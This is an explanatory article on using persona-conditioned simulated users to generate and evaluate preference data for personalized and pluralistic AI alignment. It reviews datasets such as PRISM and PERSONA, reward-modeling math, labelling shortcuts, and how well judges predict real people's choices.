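# Simulated users with detailed personas as a source of preference data for personalized and pluralistic AI

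## What is a simulated user with a detailed persona, and why use one?

A simulated user is a program, usually a prompted language model, that states preferences on a person's behalf. The prompt includes a persona, a written description of someone that ranges from one line of demographics to a page about their values, habits, life story and wishes. Researchers show the model two possible AI responses to the same request, ask which one the person described would prefer, and record the answer as a label. They use thousands of these labels to train AI systems to adapt to individuals, or to test whether existing systems do.

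The labels replace choices that real people would otherwise have to make. Chatbot companies have relied on human choices for years, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a language model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it toward the kind of response that people picked over an alternative. RLHF has mostly aimed at one average preference. Adapting to individuals takes many more choices, each with a record of who made it, and few such records exist. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Personalized and Pluralistic Preference Alignment in Large Language Models*, give this scarcity as the reason research in the area "relies heavily on user simulation".

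### One request, two people

In an invented example, someone types, "My sister wants to borrow money again. What do I say?" Response A is a two-sentence message, ready to send, that politely declines. Response B asks how earlier loans went, discusses how a refusal might affect the relationship, and ends with wording for both a yes and a no. Two people can prefer different responses without either being mistaken. Ruth, who types requests like this between hospital shifts, picks A, while Deniz, who likes to think a matter through before answering anyone, picks B.

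The prompt, the two responses and Ruth's choice together form a preference pair. Deniz's choice gives another preference pair with identical text and the opposite label. Developers collect many such pairs and train a reward model on them, that is, a model that gives each response a score r for how good it is. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

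P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b))))

Only the gap between the two scores matters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of picking a, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training runs the formula backwards: it adjusts the scores until the choices in the data become as probable as possible. (Some papers write the same rule as a ratio, the strength of a divided by the combined strength of a and b, where strength is exp(r).)

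Suppose that Ruth's reward is 2 for A and 0 for B, and that Deniz has the reverse. Over many requests of this sort, Ruth picks the A-type response 88% of the time and Deniz picks it 12% of the time. If we pool equal numbers of their labels, A wins half the time, so the single reward function that fits the data gives A and B equal reward. Two people who didn't care which response they got would produce the same pooled data, so we can't tell strong disagreement from indifference without knowing who gave each label.

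A third option makes the problem worse. Response C is a polite refusal with a sentence or two of reflection, and Ruth and Deniz both score it at 1.2. Ruth picks A over C 69% of the time and Deniz does so 23% of the time, so C beats A in 54% of the pooled comparisons and, by symmetry, beats B equally often. The pooled reward model therefore ranks C first, and a chatbot that maximizes this reward gives C to both people, although each would choose their own favourite over C 69% of the time. If everyone has to get the same response, C is a defensible pick, since its average score is 1.2, compared with 1.0 for A or B. But a system that can tell Ruth from Deniz could give each of them a response they score at 2.

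Uneven groups cause a different problem. With 70 people like Ruth and 30 like Deniz, the fitted gap between A and B is 0.63 in A's favour. This gap matches neither group's preferences, and the 30 people like Deniz receive A, which they would reject 88% of the time.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the training data, including who the person is. They show in general that standard preference learning combines the preferences of people with different hidden contexts using the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each option by how often it beats the others across all voters. Under this rule, Response C wins, and annotators can gain by misreporting what they like, as voters can in an election. Similarly, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed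 for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) points out that a single Bradley-Terry model treats differences between users as noise around one agreed ranking.

Trained reward models often give clearly different scores to two responses that people disagree about, although the invented case suggests that a pooled model would score them about equally. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared pairs on which annotators agreed with pairs on which they disagreed and found similar reward gaps for both, even when the training data included every annotator's label. So the scores may give no sign that people disagreed.

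### Personalized and pluralistic are different targets

A personalized reward model takes the user as an extra input. Xie and colleagues write it as r(x, y, u), where x is the request, y is the response and u is the user. The model should score A two points above B for Ruth and two points below B for Deniz. The Bradley-Terry formula stays the same. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), for example, uses it with a separate reward function for each type of person.

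Pluralistic alignment is the wider aim of building AI that reflects people's differing values instead of one average. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) splits it into Overton pluralism (the model gives the whole range of reasonable answers), steerable pluralism (the model can faithfully adopt a particular perspective) and distributional pluralism (the model's answers match the spread of answers in some population). *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places personalization under the steerable kind. A distributionally pluralistic reward model has to capture, for example, that 70% of a population favours A and 30% favours B, but it does not have to predict which one a given person favours. *MiCRo* (2025) describes one design, a weighted mixture of Bradley-Terry models, one for each subpopulation.

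Simulated users can match a population's spread of opinion without predicting individuals well, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A and 30% prefer answer B. If simulated users have the same 70/30 split but their preferences are assigned at random, they match the population's split but give the right label for only 58% of individuals. A judge that answers "A" for everybody is right for 70% of individuals but leaves out the minority view. An evaluation of simulated users therefore has to check individual accuracy and the spread of opinion separately.

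### Thin and rich personas

A thin persona describes Ruth only as a 58-year-old woman who works as a nurse. A rich one adds that she works nights, has two grown sons, regrets lending money to relatives, distrusts advice columns, and wants "short answers I can use at once". The PERSONA dataset (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) contains rich invented profiles, which add personality traits, core values and quirks to census demographics.

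Detailed personas are useful because thin ones leave most of a user's choices undetermined. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, call this problem persona sparsity. Their example is that you can't infer much about what someone likes to drink from knowing that they are a doctor. A longer profile doesn't necessarily fix this, because some details matter much more than others. Ruth's wish for short answers nearly determines her choice between A and B, while the fact that she has two sons is irrelevant to it. If the profile includes the relevant wish, the language model playing Ruth (the generator) mainly has to read carefully. If it doesn't, the generator has to guess from whatever it has learned about 58-year-old nurses.

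### Why records of who chose what are scarce

Most preference datasets don't record who made each choice. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, one of the most widely used, holds 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators, but does not break them down by annotator, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). Datasets that do identify people tend to have either many people with little data each or few people with a lot. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses one of each kind. After filtering, PRISM has 1,287 people with about six dialogues each, and a set of Reddit summaries has 40 people with about 3,750 labelled pairs each. *EpiPersona* (2026) calls collecting real preference data with individual identities "exceedingly difficult".

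Even with a bigger budget, each label would still cover only the two responses shown. Each new model produces new responses, and researchers would have to find Ruth again to learn what she thinks of them. Castricato and colleagues give this as a main reason for simulating users. A simulated Ruth is always available, and every research group can ask her the same questions.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) acknowledges the shortage of data but argues that the concern is overstated, because a few examples per person already improve personalized text, existing opinion surveys can be reused, and a system can choose the questions it will learn most from. If that is right, simulated users are more a convenience than a necessity. The argument applies better to training than to testing, though, since a test still needs real people to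 judge the result.

### The real datasets that serve as yardsticks

Three collections of real choices recur in this field.

| Dataset | People | Size | Amount per person | Personal information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 8,011 conversations, 68,371 ratings | median 6 conversations | survey, self-written values, wishes for AI, demographics |
| Chatbot Arena (2023 release) | 13,383 | 33,000 conversations | about 2.5 conversations on average | a user identifier only |
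| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 comparisons | median 26 conversations | demographics, plus written reasons for 44% of comparisons |

PRISM comes closest to what a test of personas needs. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited people from 75 countries in late 2023. In a survey, participants described their values in their own words, wrote a short "constitution" for how an AI should behave, and marked how much they cared about qualities such as factuality and creativity. They then talked with some of 21 language models, partly about topics that mattered to them or divided their communities, and rated up to four responses to each opening prompt on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) describe PRISM as the only public dataset that combines lasting user identifiers, preference profiles, numerical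 ratings and several candidate responses. PRISM's participants are English-speaking online workers who skew White, Western and educated.

The PRISM results show that people's preferences differ. In the US sample, people would choose even the most popular model over three others at most 45% of the time. Preferences still differed when people asked nearly the same question, such as whether God exists, so the differences do not come only from people raising different topics.

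Even a sincere self-description is modest evidence of what its writer will pick. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between the qualities people called important in the survey and the reasons they gave for their choices in conversation. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested the same link indirectly, by inverting people's ratings and checking whose inverted ratings a trained model predicted worst. The stated weight on helpfulness was most strongly related to behaviour, but the rank correlation was just 0.18. The correlation for the stated weight on "values" was slightly negative.

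Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type a request, see responses from two anonymous models and vote. It captures everyday use, but most visitors vote a few times and leave. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) kept only people with at least five preference pairs, then kept only requests with room for personal taste and pairs on which several AI judges disagreed. This left 131 of the 13,383 Chatbot Arena users and 723 people from the PRISM dataset.

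Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, ranked models separately for each of the 115 Arena users with 25 or more votes. On average, these personal rankings had a correlation of 0.04 with the pooled ranking under Bradley-Terry, and 0.43 under Elo, the rating system from chess. They interpret this as strong evidence that tastes differ. Some of the difference must be noise, which lowers correlations, because the average user in the group supplied 59 queries, which is little data for ranking 20 models.

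Community Alignment, a preference dataset from Meta, addresses the lack of variety in the responses people are asked to compare. In a separate survey of 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, Zhang and colleagues found wide variation in the values people wanted a response to express, but the English responses of 21 language models matched only 41% of those preferences. Someone mourning a loss may want words of faith, and if every candidate response is secular, their choice can't reveal that preference. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a model write several responses at once, with an instruction to represent diverse values. In tests, this raised the share of response sets with at least one traditional option from 15% to 60%. The dataset's annotators come from the same five countries, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, which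 makes disagreement directly visible. Response variety matters for simulated data too, because varied personas are of little use if the two responses they compare barely differ.

### How to measure a match

Pairwise accuracy is the share of preference pairs on which a predicted choice equals the person's actual choice. Guessing gives 50%.

Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (p - e) / (1 - e). If two judges agree on 80 of 100 pairs, and each picks the longer response 70% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 58 pairs by chance, so kappa is 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

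Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of items that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Four responses make six pairs, so two rankings that differ only by a swap of two adjacent responses have a tau of (5 - 1) / 6, or 0.67. If one ranking is the reverse of the other, tau is -1.

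These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how consistent people are with themselves. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to PRISM, participants from the original study and simulated copies of them judged the same models. Each participant both rated four models and ranked them directly. The two orderings agreed with an average tau of 0.57, and the favourite was the same in 68.8% of cases. This self-consistency ceiling is a practical limit on how well anyone can predict a person's preferences. A simulator that identifies the favourite 60% of the time therefore looks quite good, since the the practical maximum is 68.8% rather than 100%.

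A predictor can exceed this ceiling. Ruth picks the A-type response 88% of the time, so two separate answers from her agree 79% of the time, but a predictor that always predicts "A" is right 88% of the time. The PRISM-X figure also comes from comparing two kinds of question within one session, and people might be less consistent across weeks.

### Whose preference is it?

A preference label is first-person if Ruth says which response she prefers, and third-person if another person or a model guesses her preference from a description of her. Every label from a simulated user is therefore third-person. Dong and colleagues draw this distinction for evaluation and treat first-person judgement as the gold standard.

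If a language model and a human stranger read Ruth's profile and both pick B for her, their agreement shows only that they interpret the text alike, perhaps because they share a stereotype about nurses. Only Ruth's own choice could show that they are wrong, and if her persona is invented, there is no real person to ask.

A simulated user can guess a person's choice correctly without using her profile. If the generator is given Ruth's rich profile and picks A, it may have used her wish for short answers, or it may pick A for everyone because that is its choice with no persona at all (its default preference). If Ruth shares the generator's default preferences on 65 of 100 pairs, a simulated user that ignores her profile still scores 65%. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) controls for this with a judge that has no information about the evaluator, and reports how far personal information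 improves on it. With such a control and first-person labels to check against, researchers can test the central question of whether labels made from profiles carry information about the people or about the generator.

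## How is a written profile turned into preference labels?

Whether a label describes the person or the generator depends partly on how researchers make it. The best-documented case is PERSONA, a dataset for which Castricato and colleagues paired invented people with questions from PRISM. It has 1,586 personas and 317,200 preference pairs. GPT-4 wrote every response, and no real person made any of the choices. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is long out of date, but datasets from 2025 and 2026 still use variants of PERSONA's labelling rule, and a better model wouldn't remove the rule's main weakness.

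### From a census record to a persona

PERSONA starts from the Public Use Microdata Sample, in which the US Census Bureau publishes individual answers to its American Community Survey. Each row comes from one respondent, so age, work and income tend to fit together. Ordinary census tables mostly give totals, and drawing age and income from separate tables would soon produce implausible combinations, such as a child with an executive's salary. Castricato and colleagues sampled attributes from the microdata and used GPT-4 to remove the roughly 8.5% of profiles that contradicted themselves.

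The census doesn't record personality or taste, so the researchers added these themselves. They drew scores for the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) using probabilities from a standard questionnaire, the Big Five Inventory-2. They took quirks and mannerisms from a hand-picked list. GPT-4 then filled in the open-ended parts, such as lifestyle.

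A profile has 33 fields, some of them blank. One describes a 73-year-old woman born in the Philippines, a retired manager with an income of $178,900 who votes Democrat, gardens, and talks with her hands. Another describes a ten-year-old who hums while concentrating and is "Too young to have political views". These personas are detailed compared with others in this research, but no field covers what the person wants from an AI response, so Ruth's wish for "short answers I can use at once" would have no obvious place. GPT-4 has to infer how a woman would like a chatbot to answer a question such as whether God exists from her religion, party and personality scores.

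### Which questions the personas get

Castricato and colleagues began with 8,011 PRISM prompts. They dropped any without a question mark or with fewer than five words, then used GPT-4 to select the controversial ones. Of the 3,868 prompts selected, they used 3,000 for training and held out 868.

Each persona gets 150 prompts from the larger set and 50 from the held-out set, with one preference pair per prompt. That makes 200 pairs for each of 1,586 personas, or 317,200 in all. Half the pairs are for training, and the other half are for testing a model on the same persona's other preferences. The test prompts come from both the larger set, which also supplies the training prompts, and the held-out set, which no persona has in training.

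Each persona's questions are drawn at random, regardless of who the persona is. In PRISM, people chose what to talk about, so a model could learn that a certain topic usually comes from a certain kind of person and simply tailor its answers to that group. Random assignment removes this link between topic and type of person. It also produces some odd combinations, since the ten-year-old persona is as likely as any other to get a question about politics.

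### The labelling rule

For each prompt and persona, the pipeline has four steps:

1. GPT-4 answers the prompt without seeing the profile. Castricato and colleagues treat this answer as one for a "representative" user.
2. GPT-4 reads the answer alongside the profile and writes a critique of how well it would suit this person.
3. GPT-4 revises the answer to fit the critique, under instructions to be subtle and not to mention the person's attributes.
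4. The researchers record the revised answer as preferred and the original as rejected.

The label is always that user u prefers y_u, the answer rewritten for them, to y₀, the original answer. Nobody compares the two texts before assigning the label. When GPT-4 later judged the pairs while playing the user, it picked the rewrite 96% of the time, but it was judging rewrites it had written itself.

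The usual method is to sample several responses from a model and ask which is best. Castricato and colleagues avoided this because they expected heavily trained models to give responses too similar to reveal differences in taste, a problem that Community Alignment found in 21 models. Rewriting a response instead guarantees that the two versions differ and lets the researchers control how.

The rule comes from an earlier paper, *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024), which addressed the easier problem of getting a chatbot to avoid any topic its instructions ruled out. For example, an adviser on British universities shouldn't discuss American ones. A language model wrote conversations in which the chatbot discussed a forbidden topic, then rewrote the chatbot's last message to avoid it. The original and revised messages formed a preference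 pair without a ranking step.

In that project, software could check the labels. The researchers discarded a pair if the forbidden topic, such as American universities, was missing from the original message or still present in the revised one. Persona labels can't be checked this way, because no program can look up which of two answers an invented retired manager prefers.

Some evidence suggests that tailoring a response often doesn't improve it. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, extracted facts about real chatbot users from their conversations and kept those that human annotators considered relevant to a new request. Five language models then answered the request with and without those facts. Three annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. Every language model that judged the responses gave higher ratings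 than the humans did. The annotators were guessing on behalf of someone else and agreed only modestly with one another, and the models wrote new responses instead of revising old ones, so we can't treat 54.6% as PERSONA's error rate. But it does suggest that always labeling the tailored response as preferred will produce many wrong labels.

### One request, labelled both ways

The alternative to rewriting is judging, in which the simulated user chooses between two existing responses. The earlier example of Ruth, Deniz and the request about a sister who wants to borrow money illustrates the difference.

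For judging, we reuse response A (the short refusal) and response B (the longer discussion). We give the generator Ruth's profile and ask which response she would prefer, then do the same with Deniz's. If the generator interprets both profiles correctly, it picks A for Ruth and B for Deniz.

In the rewriting method, GPT-4 first answers without seeing a profile. Suppose this answer, G, is of medium length and contains a sample message and some general advice about boundaries. GPT-4 then rewrites G for each user. Ruth's version, R, keeps only the message. Deniz's version, D, cuts the advice and asks him how the last loan went.

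| Method | Ruth's label | Deniz's label | Can one rule that ignores the profile get both right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging | A over B | B over A | No |
| Rewriting | R over G | D over G | Yes: reject G |

Neither of them ever compares R with D, although that choice would tell us most about how they differ.

Judging also makes it easier to notice when the generator ignores the profiles. Ruth and Deniz would get the same label on the same pair, and anyone comparing their labels would see this. Under rewriting, GPT-4 could write nearly the same text for both of them, and the dataset would still list two personalized preferences. But judging depends on how much the available responses differ.

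A simulated user who judges responses can be defined by numerical weights instead of a written persona. In one dataset used by *PAFO* (2026), a paper on fairness in personalized reward models, every prompt comes with eight responses from strong language models, and ten existing reward models score each response. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, one for each reward model. The response with the highest weighted score is labelled as preferred for that user, and the one with the lowest is labelled as rejected. Since all users share the same eight responses, a response can be preferred for one user and rejected for another.

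PERSONA's prompts would make Deniz's rewrite worse than the example suggests. For every persona, the critique instructions include the sentence "The demographic prefers short answers." The revision instructions require fewer tokens (word pieces) than the original had, and add, "If you make it longer you are a BAD CHATGPT." These instructions are probably there because language models tend to pad their revisions, which could teach a reward model that longer is better. But they introduce the opposite bias. Deniz might well have wanted a longer answer than G, and the instructions don't allow one. If GPT-4 always obeyed them, picking the shorter response would reproduce every label in the dataset.

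### The tailored-text shortcut

A personalized reward model r(x, y, u) trained on rewritten pairs can get every label right without using the profile. In every pair, one response is GPT-4's ordinary answer and the other is a revision of it, so the model only has to learn to tell ordinary answers from revisions, whether by length or by some other consistent difference.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, where they explain how they built their synthetic users. If each persona had its own responses, they write, "No two users would ever judge the same item", so a single scoring rule could fit everyone's labels just by recognizing tailored responses. High accuracy on such data wouldn't show that a model had learned what each user wants.

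We can measure how much a dataset forces a model to use the profile. If a share m of users prefer the more popular of two responses, a scoring rule that ignores the user can get at most m of the labels on that pair right. Ruth and Deniz disagree about A and B, so m is 50%. If only one user labels each pair, m is 100%, however much the users differ.

Reward models pick up cues of this sort when the data contain them. Eldagla and colleagues found an accidental example in the published code for LoRe, a method that builds each user's reward from a few shared components. The code stored the preferred response as plain text and the rejected one as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around every rejected response. The labels came from real people, but the model could tell the responses apart by punctuation. Its accuracy on held-out pairs was about 98%, and it fell to about 59% when the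 formatting was fixed.

Wordiness can be a subtler sign that a response was tailored. *PersonaFeedback* (Tao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) is a test for which nine human evaluators chose the response that best suited an invented persona. In the easy part, where the alternative was often a generic response, the response that an existing reward model scored as more verbose was the correct one 84% of the time on questions written for a particular persona, and 82% on general questions. The verbosity score doesn't measure how well a response suits the persona. On the hard pairs, where both responses were personalized to some degree, the figures dropped to 61% and 67%.

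Tao and colleagues also trained reward models on 10,000 response pairs, labeled with a simplified version of PERSONA's rule. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one response with the profile and one without, and the researchers labeled the one written with the profile as preferred. They compared these reward models with ones trained only on general helpfulness data. The results below are for the questions written for a particular persona.

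| Model trained | Easy pairs: helpfulness data only | Easy pairs: with persona pairs added | Hard pairs: helpfulness data only | Hard pairs: with persona pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 33.6% | 85.9% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.6% | 88.7% | 62.7% | 64.8% |
| Gemma-2B | 71.7% | 88.5% | 57.3% | 61.0% |

The persona pairs raised accuracy by 17 to 52 points on easy pairs and by 2 to 4 points on hard ones. We would expect this gap if the models had mostly learned to recognize personalized text. But it could also arise because human evaluators agreed less on the hard pairs, which leaves less for any model to learn.

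*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) changes how the rejected response is written. A language model is given the user's criteria and writes the preferred response using them, then writes the rejected one to deliberately avoid them. Both are meant to be fluent, so that they differ only in how well they fit the user's wishes. This should weaken cues such as general quality. But each pair is still tied to a single user, and a response written to avoid a requirement may have a gap that readers notice even without knowing whose requirement it was.

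Eldagla and colleagues address this by having all users judge the same material. For each of 60 prompts, a language model wrote 20 responses, one strong and one weak on each of ten qualities. The pairs for all 60 synthetic users came from this pool of 1,200 responses. Each user is a list of positive and negative weights on the ten qualities, which is simpler than a written persona, and a formula computes the labels. At least two users disagreed on 37% of the distinct pairs. The best single scoring rule for all users reached 52% accuracy on held-out pairs, barely better than guessing. Rules fitted to each user reached 91%, so a model has to learn about individuals to do well on this dataset.

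PERSONA could support a similar test. Each of its 1,586 personas has 150 training-set prompts, and an average prompt in that set is shared by about 79 personas, so there are dozens of rewritten answers to the same question. We could ask each simulated user to choose between their own rewrite and someone else's. Both answers would be tailored to someone, so the user couldn't find their own just by picking the tailored one. An even easier check is to give a trained reward model the wrong person's profile. If its accuracy hardly changes, it wasn't using the profile.

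The shortcut matters less for a model that learns to write responses. If we train a chatbot to imitate R when given Ruth's profile and D when given Deniz's, it has to use the profiles, because the target texts differ. But it learns to tailor responses the way GPT-4 does, which may not be what people like Ruth want.

### Which parts of a profile change the labels?

A 33-field profile could be no more useful than a short one if only one field, such as political party, affected the generator's output. To test for this, Castricato and colleagues built 40 small personas for each attribute, each with three other attributes, then made a copy of each persona with the tested attribute added. They took 20 questions with baseline answers and revised the answers for each persona. They used Cohen's kappa to measure agreement between the choices made with the three-attribute and four-attribute versions.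 A low kappa means that the added attribute changed many choices. They concluded that "no single attribute overpowers the persona".

The test can show that the generator responds to a line in the profile, but not that it responds correctly. If adding "veteran" changes six choices out of 20, real veterans might differ from other people on all six of those questions or on none of them.

Kappa is also hard to interpret with only 20 questions. If each version of a persona picks the revised answer half the time, one disagreement in 20 gives a kappa of 0.9. If both pick it 96% of the time, they would agree on 92% of questions by chance, and the same disagreement gives a kappa of about 0.35. The values are therefore more useful for comparing attributes than for measuring how much any one of them matters. The small personas are another limitation, because an attribute probably has more effect when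 added to three others than when added to 32.

Castricato and colleagues had models summarize the parts of a persona relevant to a question before answering it. The summaries omitted age and lifestyle most often, so these may be the details that the models ignored. Different models omitted much the same details. Summarizing first scored highest of the methods the researchers compared, with a language model as the judge.

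Sensitivity to many attributes isn't necessarily good, because models can treat more facts about a user as relevant than people do. In their study of real users' conversations, Zhang and colleagues asked people and language models which facts about a user should affect the response to a given request. Each human annotator marked about 20% of the facts as relevant, while the models marked 40–60%. The models agreed with one another (average kappa 0.60) much more than they agreed with the humans (0.30). In one case, a small model marked a user's creativity as relevant to a simple factual question. A generator with the same tendency, asked to rewrite a response for a 33-field profile, will probably bring in the user's interest in gardening where a real gardener would see no connection.

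### Conversations instead of pairs

In some pipelines from 2026, simulated users reveal their preferences while talking to an assistant. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) takes its personas from Nemotron-Personas-USA, a public set built from census statistics, and leaves out anyone under 18. The profiles supply background, such as a job or a dog, and the preferences emerge later from simulated daily life. For example, a dog owner has routines that an assistant could help with.

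*Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes PersonaGym, whose profiles cover much of what PERSONA's leave out. Alongside a user's role and education, they can specify response length, formatting, depth of explanation, attitude to risk and how rushed the user is. The pipeline hides some of these features at random, and a language model turns the rest into instructions for the simulated user.

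Three models then produce a conversation. The user model starts with a task from a public dataset, such as a maths problem or a coding request, and half the time rephrases it in the persona's style. The assistant model answers without access to the profile. The user model replies in character and either asks for changes or stops. A third model, the "distractor", makes the user's messages messier, for example by adding typos, removing a detail such as a budget or deadline, or making the request contradict itself. The resulting dataset, PersonaAtlas, has about 2,000 personas and more than 10,000 conversations.

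PersonaGym partly avoids PERSONA's shortcut. The assistant doesn't know whom it is writing for, so no response shows signs of having been rewritten. But each conversation has its own responses, so we still can't see two users disagree about the same text.

Hiding features in PersonaGym gives some users less detailed personas. The user model receives only the remaining features, so a hidden preference for short answers doesn't affect its behaviour. The hidden features are therefore less realistic than they sound, because a real person's unrecorded traits still affect what they choose.

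Ma and colleagues also label responses differently, counting a response as satisfying if the user stops there and as unsatisfying if the user writes again. In one of their sample conversations, the user asks for a review of a television series and gets a revised version on the second try. The user's reply begins, "This is closer, thanks", and then asks for fewer spoilers, so the second version is labeled unsatisfying, just like the first. The rule can also count curiosity as dissatisfaction. The profiles include how readily the person asks follow-up questions, and a persona marked as a "deep dive" type may keep writing because the answer was interesting.

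Ma and colleagues had human annotators check samples of the data. The annotators rated the match between profiles and messages at 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the plausibility of the noisy messages at 4.9. They agreed with the satisfied-or-not label 89% of the time, but they were asked whether the user would probably write again. That question tests whether the conversation is believable rather than whether the user disliked the response, since a user might also follow up out of curiosity.

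## How often do persona-conditioned judges pick what the real person picked?

PersonaGym's annotators could check whether a simulated user was believable, but checking whether it is accurate requires data from a real person who has both described themselves and made some choices. Researchers hide the choices, give the description to a persona-conditioned judge (a language model asked which option that person would prefer), and count how often the judge's choices match the person's. Dong and colleagues ran the first systematic test of this kind in 2024, with four models and four datasets.

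Only the PRISM part of the test is about preferences between AI responses. The judge was given two responses that a participant had rated, plus nine facts such as the participant's age, religion and country of birth. It wasn't given the participants' self-written values or their "constitutions" for AI. For OpinionQA, which consists of US survey questions from Pew Research, the judge predicted which of two options a respondent had chosen. For the other two datasets, it predicted which of two texts a person had written. The texts were reactions to a news article in Empathetic Conversation and Reddit responses in Personal Reddit.

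| Dataset | What the judge guesses | GPT-4 | Command R+ | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Reddit | who wrote a response | 94.6% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 79.6% |
| PRISM | preferred AI response | 72.8% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 65.6% |
| OpinionQA | survey answer | 63.5% | 61.6% | 62.9% | 56.9% |
| Empathetic Conversation | who wrote a reaction | 59.1% | 54.1% | 50.7% | 52.9% |

Random guessing would give 50%. The Personal Reddit scores are high because the task is close to text matching. Other researchers built that dataset to test whether models can infer personal facts from posts, so the posts contain clues to those facts. Dong and colleagues compare the task to matching a profile that contains "I enjoy outdoor activities" with either "I love hiking" or a preference for films indoors. A judge can get this right without knowing anything about people. Excluding Personal Reddit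 lowers GPT-4's average from 72.5% to 65.1%.

### Profiles with nothing relevant in them

Dong and colleagues mainly blame persona sparsity, meaning that the profiles often lack the relevant details. Empathetic Conversation is an extreme case because its news articles are mostly very negative and were meant to provoke empathy. People therefore react in similar ways, and it is hard to tell from someone's age and income which reaction is theirs.

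Their remedy was to have the judge rate its certainty from 1 to 100. The instructions reserved low numbers for profiles with little evidence and high numbers for profiles with "direct and explicit evidence". Users of the judge can then keep only the answers above a certainty threshold, which Dong and colleagues set at 80. On PRISM, GPT-4 got 108 of its 120 high-certainty cases right, which is 90% (the paper prints 90.8%). Its accuracy on the other 871 cases was 70%. On OpinionQA, it was right on 80% of 480 high-certainty cases and 60% of the remaining 2,535. The filter therefore keeps only about an eighth of the PRISM cases and a sixth of the OpinionQA cases.

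How often a judge reports high certainty also depends heavily on the model. GPT-3.5 reported high certainty on 2,890 of 2,992 OpinionQA cases and got 57% of those right, while Command R+ reported high certainty on two of 3,015.

A further experiment suggests that certainty means different things on the two datasets. Dong and colleagues cut the profile to one field, the person's religion. On OpinionQA, GPT-4's high-certainty cases fell from 480 to 10 and its overall accuracy fell from 63.4% to 58.8%, as expected if certainty reflects how much the profile reveals. On PRISM, GPT-4 still had 92 high-certainty cases and got 88% of them right. Its overall accuracy, calculated from the published counts, was 72.7% both with religion alone and with all nine fields.

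Dong and colleagues say this is because many PRISM pairs contain one response that is plainly better, whoever is asking. If so, the 90% figure mostly reflects GPT-4's ability to spot the better response. Using the filter to clean up training data for personalization would then tend to keep the pairs on which everybody agrees and discard the ones on which people differ.

### Can people guess better from the same profile?

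A low score could mean that the model uses the profiles poorly or that the profiles contain too little information. To find out which, Dong and colleagues recruited 30 Americans to guess the answers to 300 OpinionQA items from the same profiles, with three people guessing each item. The majority guess was right 63.3% of the time, against 62.3% for GPT-4, a difference of three items. Individual guessers were right 59.6% of the time.

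This is decent evidence, though not proof, that the information in the profiles was what limited accuracy, at least for OpinionQA. If GPT-4 had been missing obvious clues, people should have beaten it. But the human guessers and GPT-4 may rely on the same stereotypes and miss the same signals, and a statistical model fitted to thousands of real respondents might predict answers better from the same ten demographic fields. Always choosing the most popular answer would also beat both GPT-4 and the human guessers if the questions split 65 to 35 on average.

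GPT-4 was right on 38 of the 48 items where it was most certain (79%), and the human majority was right on 30 of the 42 where people were most certain (71%). With so few items, the gap could easily be chance, though Dong and colleagues describe it as GPT-4 surpassing people.

Models newer than GPT-4 are presumably better readers, but good reading can't recover a preference that the profile gives no hint of.

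### Agreement among people who only read the profile

Many papers instead validate their simulated users by comparing the model's guesses about a person's preferences with those of human raters who have read that person's profile. Both sets of labels are third-person, and the scores are often much higher than those Dong and colleagues got with first-person labels.

PERSONA includes a human check of this type. Castricato and colleagues had 80 people imitate 20 invented personas, with four people assigned to each. Each person answered 10 questions, and the researchers compared the majority choice from three of the four with the model's choice. For GPT-4, Cohen's kappa was mostly between 0.6 and 0.8. With 10 questions and choices split about evenly, one disagreement gives a kappa of 0.8 and two give 0.6, so GPT-4 typically differed from the majority on one or two questions per persona.

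Castricato and colleagues are inconsistent about which models agreed most with people. In the text, they write that Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large agreed with people more than GPT-4 and Qwen 2 72B did, but then cite GPT-4's high agreement as support for the whole approach. One figure caption lists Llama 3 70B both among the models with the most agreement and among those with "relatively low accuracy". The check therefore supports the general claim that these models interpret a persona much as people do, but it's a poor guide to which model to use.

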